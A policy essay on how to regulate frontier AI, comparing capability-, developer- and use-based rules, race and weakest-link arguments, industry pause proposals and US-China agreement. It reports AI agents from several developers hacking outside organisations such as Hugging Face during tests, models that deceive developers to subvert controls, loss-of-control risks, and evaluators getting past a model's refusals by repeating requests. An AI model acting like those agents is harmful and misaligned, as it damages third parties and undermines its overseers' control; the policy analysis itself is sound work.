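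It would probably also be cheaper to use. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Existing laws already leave some of these models out. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though it calls this figure speculative. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1% as much, for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026. The two score almost the same on Epoch's index, at 147 and 148. On these estimates, California's compute test would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. Yet xAI can still filter requests to its model, while Moonshot has no such control over downloaded copies.

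Capability is a difficult trigger for rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if a dangerous capability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a reason not to look for it. They add that such capabilities are likely to appear during training, when it is hardest to tell what a model can do. A duty to test only models with the capability would also be circular, because nobody would know which models those were until someone had tested them.

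Lawmakers could avoid both problems by presuming that any large model is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. This would remove the incentive to avoid testing, but who had to test would then depend on the size of the model or the company. A capability rule therefore needs a separate criterion to determine who must test.

### The case for the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach rules to the developer. Their illustrative rule covers any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems, so regulators could focus their limited expertise on a few organisations.

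They argue mainly that some of the worst failures have little to do with any one model's properties. A foreign state might steal a powerful training method that a company had guarded badly. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety body. Models can also be dangerous in combination. A company might own a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them, and testing either one alone would not reveal what they could do together.

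A developer rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Companies constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a safety report for each new one must specify how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found in anything they are training, storing or running, with extra reports before especially risky decisions.

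The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, because a law that covered only product releases would not have applied to the internal evaluation behind it. An article on the legal site Lawfare criticizes deployment-focused rules for the same reason, arguing that some of the most serious future risks may come from how companies use models internally.

A developer could evade a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. American courts and regulators can already treat such companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think a split would be easy to spot because there are so few developers.

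Diffusion is a harder problem for them. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for the largest developers would still be useful but might not be enough. They concede that they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate other developers. A spending trigger also favours followers, since reproducing a capability usually costs less than reaching it first.

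### The case for use

Supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment without licences or technical standards for their models. Such rules place responsibility on the people who know what a model is being used for. A bank knows that it is deciding on a loan, while the developer may see only a request to summarise some figures. Many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

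Use rules can still be burdensome. Texas seriously considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to draft a job advertisement with a language model. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states have proposed bills with the same basic framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use-based rules may be warranted. A law that covered only final decisions on loans or jobs would avoid much of this burden.

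A more basic problem with regulating use is that a dangerous ability can do harm before anyone puts it to a regulated use, as happened at Hugging Face. A thief can copy a model's parameters before the developer sells it. If training has made a model deceptive, its users are unlikely to notice and may be among the victims.

Rules on use also rely on punishing people afterwards. That works fairly well against a lender that discriminates, because victims can complain, courts can award damages and the lender has a business to protect. It offers little protection against a group willing to release a pathogen and expecting to die or escape.

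### How existing laws combine them

California and Illinois base their rules on a model's training compute and its developer's revenue, and largely leave developers to address capabilities in their own policies. Both the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and add duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Illinois' governor signed its act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

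| Who | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer above the compute threshold | Publish a basic report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same report; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Those with revenue above $500 million as well | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same, with the framework required from 2028; file a disclosure statement from 2027; pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

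The California bill addresses capability through the safety framework, in which a company must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses those thresholds. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators folded that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They added the revenue test to spare smaller start-ups. Assembly committee amendments first set it at $100 million, and the final figure was $500 million.

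The European Union comes closer to a capability rule. Its strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", and it uses compute only as grounds for presuming that a model has them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the thresholds itself as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, whereas California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. The center wants the US Congress to have CAISI develop a definition that is based on the capabilities relevant to the risks and can change over time.

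### Four hard cases

Four developers differ from a large American company that sells access to its model, and each kind of rule works poorly on at least one of them.

| Case | Capability-based rule | Entity-based rule (spending above $1 billion) | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-person firm trains an open-weight model further until it is much better at hacking | Applies, if regulators find out | Does not apply | Applies only to what the firm and its customers do with the model |
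| A state laboratory with no revenue | Applies, if the law binds governments | Applies, if the law binds governments | Offers little, because a state rarely prosecutes its own agencies |
| A company uses a model only in-house | Applies once the model has the capability | Applies | Applies only if the law regulates that kind of internal work |
| A Chinese company publishes a model's parameters | Applies in principle, but nobody can recall the copies | Applies if the company spends enough and the law reaches it | Applies to users in the country that made the law |

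California's law probably wouldn't cover the small firm. The retrained model might be above the compute threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, and this firm used very little. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, which leaves more room to argue that the firm is covered. Even if it were, it wouldn't have to write a safety framework or pay for an audit, because its revenue would be too low.

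Illinois excludes state laboratories entirely, because it defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. In California, a laboratory without revenue could not count as a large developer. The revenue test can also exempt private companies that have investors but few customers. A start-up that raised $5 billion and spent $2 billion on research, but had no sales, would escape the heavier duties in both states. It would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, so annual spending is a better test than revenue of which developers can build something dangerous.

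Both states deal with in-house use better than a rule about product releases would, because they require large developers to assess and manage its risks. Their rules on reporting incidents are narrower. A critical safety incident must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report it might have depended on whether the agents' conduct legally counted as deception.

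American laws and policies do the least to control the Chinese release, Kimi K2.5. It used about a seventeenth of the compute needed to trigger the California and Illinois laws, and less than the level at which Europe presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk also leaves out open-source models. A domestic law can still punish people who misuse the model and stop local companies from offering it as a service.

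A sensible law could attach different rules to the developer, the capability and the use. Annual spending or training compute would determine which organisations must test their models and let inspectors examine their security. The capabilities found in those tests would determine the safeguards, and anyone who modified a model already known to be dangerous would have to test the result. Ordinary criminal and consumer law would deal with use. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out something like this. They would treat a capability trigger with caution, but accept that duties might be reasonable for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities.

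### Falling costs and the time a limit can buy

A rule that applies to models above a fixed level of capability becomes harder to enforce every year, because more organisations can afford to reach that level. Suppose the first model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls to a third each year. It would cost about $111 million after two years, $12 million after four and $1.4 million after six. If the number of organisations that could afford it tripled each year, 10 would become 90 after two years and 7,290 after six. Once any of them published the model's parameters, everyone else would pay little more than the price of the computers to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

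In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses this trend to distinguish two aims. A government that wants to track the most advanced AI at any time can watch the few organisations with the largest computing clusters. But one that wants to stop criminals from gaining a given ability, such as hacking a power grid, has to control more people and machines each year, so its rules would become more invasive and less effective.

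She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under scrutiny, because soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, enriched uranium has remained a physical bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that enforcing the limits on nuclear weapons has still taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

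This objection is decisive against a permanent line for most kinds of misuse, but much weaker against a temporary one. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between people seeing a dangerous capability coming and its becoming widely available, during which society can build defences. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping infrastructure operators change their security practices, building defensive tools with the best models and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly recommend reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread, since controlling the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers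 grows.

If people can foresee a capability *F* months before a frontier model has it, and it takes another *L* months to spread, they have a buffer of *F* + *L* months in which to prepare. If *F* is 3, *L* is 6 and hospitals need 18 months to replace or disconnect vulnerable equipment, the hospitals would be nine months short. A rule that stopped developers from publishing models with the capability for another nine months would close the gap, and during that time it might have to bind a few dozen organisations rather than thousands. Better forecasting would lengthen the buffer without restricting anyone.

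A capability limit meant to give defenders time should come with a list of defences and a review date, and governments should relax it as the defences come into use. Unless those defences are put in place, a delay achieves little, because attackers will face the same unprepared hospitals a few months later.

Toner accepts that this might not work if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Attackers can also learn where a flaw is from the fix itself. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users had received them. In such cases, defenders have to deliver repairs faster as well as find them sooner.

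Toner also limits her argument to misuse. People have long adapted to tools that criminals acquire, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. She is less optimistic that adaptation would protect them from losing control of such machines. An acceleration of AI research would begin inside the few companies with the most computing power, and outsiders would have no vulnerabilities to patch. Rules for large developers suit that danger better than a buffer does, because inspectors would know which companies to visit.

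## Why competing companies might all have to be bound

There are two separate arguments for binding all of the few companies that inspectors would visit, rather than only some of them. The weakest-link argument is that one careless developer can cause a catastrophe however careful the others are, which would be true even if developers never competed. The race argument is that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, so each company takes fewer precautions than it would if a rule bound them all. This pressure would exist even if every company were equally careful.

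### One careless developer

Suppose ten companies can build a dangerous model, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one company does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. The table shows how this chance changes when a rule cuts the risk from each company it covers to 0.1%.

| Situation | Risk from each of nine companies | Risk from the tenth | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
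|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2% | 2% | 18.3% |
| The rule covers nine companies | 0.1% | 2% | 2.9% |
| No rule, and the tenth company is reckless | 2% | 20% | 33.3% |
| The rule covers all but the reckless company | 0.1% | 20% | 20.7% |
| The rule covers only the reckless company | 2% | 0.1% | 16.7% |

A rule that misses one ordinary company still removes most of the danger. But if the tenth company is reckless, binding the other nine lowers the total risk only from 33.3% to 20.7%, and binding the reckless company alone would lower it more. Missing the riskiest developers is a serious problem for voluntary schemes, because the companies most willing to join are probably the ones that were already careful.

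A partial rule could also backfire by driving customers and researchers to the company outside it. If each of the ten companies starts with a 2% risk, the unbound company's risk would have to rise to about 17.6% before the public was worse off than with no rule. That is a large increase, but it could happen if that company developed the most capable model.

Real risks are not independent, because developers use similar training methods and sometimes the same contractors, so one mistake can turn up in several companies. If each company's own risk stays the same, shared causes make it more likely that several companies fail together but less likely that at least one fails. The 18.3% estimate for at least one failure is therefore probably somewhat too high.

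The incidents of 2026 suggest that the danger extends beyond one company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from four developers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and during tests Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini hacked three companies and Meta's Muse hacked one. Google's incidents happened in May, but it disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

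None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

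The weakest-link argument applies only to developers whose models are capable enough to cause the harm, and it is strongest for harms that one developer can cause alone. For harms that add up, such as ordinary fraud, each company's precautions help roughly in proportion to its number of users, so it matters less if some companies are not bound.

### The cost of holding back alone

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the race argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

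Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while team B has a capability of 0.5 and chooses 0.7. Subtracting safety from capability gives A a score of −0.3 and B a score of −0.2, so B wins. The world then faces a 30% chance of disaster from the less capable and less careful team. If A expects this, it has a reason to lower its own safety level.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on cutting corners than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows roughly how much safety it must give up to win.

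This result weakens the case for companies publishing measures of their progress, as OpenAI has done with perplexity. But the model leaves out agreements between teams, which real companies might make. They would struggle to agree on a limit without some information about who is close to it.

Whether companies can escape a race depends on what each would gain by cheating. In the table below, two companies each choose whether to hold back or race. The invented figures are each outcome's value to company A and then to company B, in billions of dollars, including any value each company places on avoiding a catastrophe.

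| Company A | Company B | When trust is enough | When cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 7 | 0, 13 |
| Races | Holds back | 7, 0 | 13, 0 |
| Races | Races | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

When trust is enough, a company that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, getting 10 instead of 7. It races only if it fears that the rival will. With these figures, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. Public promises and visits from outside evaluators could raise its confidence to that level without any threat of punishment.

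When cheating pays, a company gets 13 by racing against a rival that holds back, and only 10 by holding back itself. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 4 each, although both would prefer 10. More trust would not help, because a company that is sure of its rival's restraint can profit from it. An agreement will hold only if cheating brings a penalty large enough that:

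chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

The gain here is $3 billion. If an inspector has a 20% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty must exceed $15 billion to deter cheating. If the chance is 60%, it must exceed $5 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be far too small even if inspectors caught every cheat. A regulator could instead penalize a company by blocking its model's release, which would take away much of the company's expected gain.

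### What companies promised and what they did

Joe Benton, a former member of an Anthropic safety team, wrote in September that many safety researchers he knows feel their firms are trapped in a race where less conscientious firms replace any that stops, and any that continues may help cause enormous damage. Știrile ProTV quotes his post in *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, a Romanian version of an Associated Press report.

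Company policies show the same pressure. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's 2025 framework, still in use in September 2026, lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. That month, its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the framework requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

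Both companies nevertheless held back some work in 2026. After its pauses in August, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Small-scale internal research continued, according to Mynavi News, a Japanese news site. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

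These pauses show that a leading company can hold back on its own for several weeks, but they are much weaker evidence that it would do so for a year. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One such delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and two would use up almost all of it.

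OpenAI's pauses also came after its agents had attacked another company, when carrying on as usual would have done unusual harm to OpenAI's reputation. Both companies kept releasing new models during the autumn. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before it announced its delay, although it then put further general releases of frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article on a political blog. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has rated its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra had not reached that level in September.

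Holding back may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The company had been public for only eleven days, and other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not treat the announcement as a disaster.

Amodei argues that competition can raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Similarly, after Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,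 Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

However, it is easier for a company to match a rival's promise than to keep it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both commitments but reports that the companies are not providing full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The behaviour of Anthropic and OpenAI fits the situation in which trust is enough. Both wrote conditions about their rivals, as a company would if it were willing to hold back, but not alone. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. But other companies may have different incentives, especially those that are behind and would gain most from the leaders' restraint. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which wasn't cheating because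 Google had not agreed to stop.

The weakest-link and race arguments reinforce each other. If even one company with a dangerous model would gain from cheating, the others cannot rely on trust, and a rule needs a penalty that would deter that company.

### Who would enforce each proposal

People inside the industry and the US government proposed several plans in the second half of 2026. The plans differ most in who would make a reluctant company comply.

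| Proposal | What it would do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from company employees | Develop the means to slow automated AI research if necessary | Nobody yet; the signatories want the US government to support an international effort |
| Amodei's September essay | Place evaluators inside companies, set common standards in democratic countries and seek global coordination | The companies at first, then governments |
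| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Commit six companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Nobody with legal power |
| Amodei's November essay | Require tests, evaluators, waiting periods and matching safeguards by law | A government agency that could block a model |
| OpenAI's November statement | Limit AI's intelligence relative to people's and require proof of safeguards at successive thresholds | Not specified |

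More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter, including Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. They called for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagree about the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

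President Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that he planned to name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit explained in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that it is voluntary and has no legal force. The accord could help if companies only need more confidence in each other, but it does little to deter a company that would profit from cheating.

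Amodei's November essay goes furthest towards a penalty. Diario TI and Mynavi News describe the five principles he wants Congress to adopt for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
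3. Every company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models until 60 to 90 days had passed, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

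Amodei did not propose values for these thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency. But his position had become considerably stricter in five months. In June he had asked only for a power to block or deter a model's deployment (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

The waiting period is meant to keep people involved in AI research and prevent full recursive self-improvement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because a fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. If a company takes six months to turn one model into a better one, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about nine months. If automation cuts the work to one month, the same wait makes the cycle about four months, four times as long as it would otherwise be.

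This overstates the effect, since researchers could keep using older models during the wait. Even if building a successor took no time, a 90-day wait would still allow about four generations a year. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, which would stretch a one-month cycle only to about six weeks. Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the wait he proposes for the law, and he presents his company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

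OpenAI published its statement hours after Amodei's essay. It wants any limit to move as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Companies could go past the first threshold only if people could still monitor the models. Perplexity would be one of the measures used to define that threshold. OpenAI calls on every frontier company to accept the same commitment, but it gives the government no specific role and does not say who would decide whether a company had met the monitoring condition.

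Elsewhere, OpenAI has asked for binding law. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national regulation based on capability, covering only the handful of companies that develop the most capable systems. But the details are still thin. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules described preemption, meaning federal rules that override state ones, far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess the models. If Congress passed such a law before those parts existed, companies could escape the state rules with no effective federal limit in their place.

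### The antitrust objection

Competitors that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between two rivals not to build better models could raise prices or deny customers products they want. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the US government might grant antitrust exemptions so that companies could agree on safety standards.

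A law that binds every company avoids most of this problem, because each company can obey it without making any agreement with its rivals. An antitrust exemption carries more risk. Executives who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or divide up customers, and the public would find it hard to tell whether a delay was meant for safety or for profit. A government could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to the safety standard and the measurements behind it, setting an end date, and having an official attend the meetings.

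Antitrust law most hinders voluntary coordination on the pace of AI development, where the race argument suggests coordination is most needed. A company can promise on its own to let evaluators work in its offices, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its main competitor on how fast both will improve their models.

### Would common rules protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere but argues that all of his September proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei wants the government to make everyone adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses.

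Supporters reply that small companies would be exempt. The framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

An exemption based on size would not help a mid-sized challenger, which would have to pay for evaluators and reports as soon as it became large enough to compete. It would also leave out the small firm that retrains an open-weight model for hacking, even though the weakest-link argument is a reason to bind such firms too.

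The state could ease the conflict by basing the safeguards on a model's capabilities and paying for the first tests of a small company's model. A start-up would then face heavy costs only if the tests found something dangerous. Taxpayers would bear some of the expense, and officials would still need a way to find small companies whose models are worth testing.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei thinks hard about how to control AI but not at all about how to control the officials who could shut it down. This is not quite fair, because in his June essay Amodei proposes limiting the power to block models to four risks (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research) and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But he did not explain how that protection would work. A government that could block any frontier model could threaten a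 company for political reasons, so courts would need to be able to review its decisions quickly.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators can restrain a company that hosts them voluntarily. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose severe fines. He expects poorly paid evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the company they monitor. Amodei's November proposal partly answers these concerns by making access compulsory, and he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A law would still have to settle who pays the evaluators and how soon they may join a company they have examined.

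### The case for a ban

Other critics think these proposals are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI, quoted by the progressive American news site Common Dreams, thinks nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. A 90-day wait would still permit four generations a year, which lends some support to his complaint.

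Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make the more basic objection that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. Companies could then continue just as dangerously with official approval. If Westover and Sheffield are right, the proposed law could be worse than no approval system, because hospitals and governments might rely on a wrongly certified model that they would otherwise distrust.

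Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects the technology to bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be safe, or how he would find out if he is wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company, because only that answer would show how much of his opposition depends on competition.

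A ban would still have to bind every company. Because it is the strictest common limit, a company would gain the most by breaking it, so the penalty would have to be correspondingly larger. A ban would be simpler to apply in that regulators would not have to decide whether each new set of safeguards was good enough, though they would still have to decide when a model counted as superintelligent.

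Anthropic's lobbying also affects how much weight its proposals deserve. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's ideas but notes that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. In his November essay, Amodei takes almost the opposite position and now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Bullock suggests that Congress write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

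### The view that nobody needs to slow down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A rule that bound every American company would slow them all, so it would not decide which of them wins. It could slow them relative to Chinese companies, and how much that matters depends on what China does.

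Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but did not expect research to slow. He thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. This would reduce misuse by customers, but the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. Withholding a model also does not stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

The most serious argument against slowing down is that people would wait longer for the benefits. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year through new treatments, a six-month delay would lead to 500,000 deaths. To save as many lives as were lost, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points if the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, or by 0.05 points if it would kill a billion.

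People who consider such catastrophes extremely unlikely can therefore reasonably oppose a general slowdown. They have less reason to oppose a rule that blocks a model only when its safeguards are too weak for its capabilities, because a company that keeps its safeguards up to date would lose little time. Companies would lose more time if regulators set the thresholds badly or took months to approve good safeguards, so a practical law would need deadlines for regulators' decisions as well as for companies' reports.

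## Agreement between rival states

A national law would leave foreign companies free to keep developing dangerous capabilities, so a common limit would need the agreement of at least the United States and China, which lead the field and distrust each other. They are unlikely to agree to limit everything that worries safety researchers, but they might agree to limit a few capabilities that both would be better off without.

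### A test of shared fear

One way to find those capabilities is to ask whether each side fears the capability in anyone's hands, including its own. A government that fears a capability only in its rival's hands has a reason to cheat on any agreement, because it would most like to be the only one with that capability. If it also fears the consequences of having the capability itself, it has a reason to hold back even if it doubts its rival.

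Let *b* be what a capability is worth to a state that has it alone, *q* the chance that it gets out of that state's control through theft, misuse or accident, and *H* the damage this would do at home. The state should want a limit on itself if *q* × *H* is greater than *b*.

Two invented examples show how the answer can differ. Suppose a country would gain $5 billion by publishing a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, but doing so would create a 1% chance of a pandemic costing the country $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the country should not publish the model, whatever its rival does. Now suppose a secret hacking system is worth $20 billion to the same country's intelligence services, but there is a 5% chance that somebody steals it and does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the country will want to keep the system.

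Biological misuse by terrorists or other non-state groups passes the test most clearly, because a pathogen released in one country can soon reach the other. But a government may want its own defence laboratories to have the capability. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted. Rivals are therefore more likely to agree on who may use a model with this capability than on whether anyone may build one.

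Rival governments have reason to cooperate on preventing loss of control if both believe it could happen, since a system that nobody can shut down threatens its owner first. OpenAI's own agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face, another American company. But a government that trusts its engineers to control such a system will see it as an advantage. Rivals have much less reason to limit automated AI research, a likely route to losing control, because each side wants faster research. They might therefore agree that people must always be able to shut a system down, but not agree to limit the research that could make this harder.

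Both governments have mixed interests in restricting AI that can carry out cyberattacks, because they fear criminals and unsupervised agents but also employ hackers themselves. Their view could change if their hacking systems became more likely to be stolen. In 2017 a group of hackers published a hacking tool built by the US National Security Agency, which was then used in the WannaCry attack to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. In the invented example, the country would be better off without its hacking system if the chance of theft exceeded 20%.

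Military advantage is, almost by definition, a poor basis for agreement between rival states, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The exception is mistakes that the owner of an AI system could not undo. A nuclear launch caused by a faulty AI system would be a disaster for the country that launched as well as for its target.

| Capability | Do states fear it in a rival's hands? | Do they fear it in their own? | What both might limit |
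|---|---|---|---|
| Helping non-state groups make biological weapons | Yes | Yes, if the public can use it | Publication and unvetted access |
| Escaping human control | Yes | Yes, if they think it could happen | Running systems that people cannot shut down |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Mostly no | Criminal use and attacks by unsupervised agents |
| Military advantage | Yes | No | AI control over nuclear weapons |

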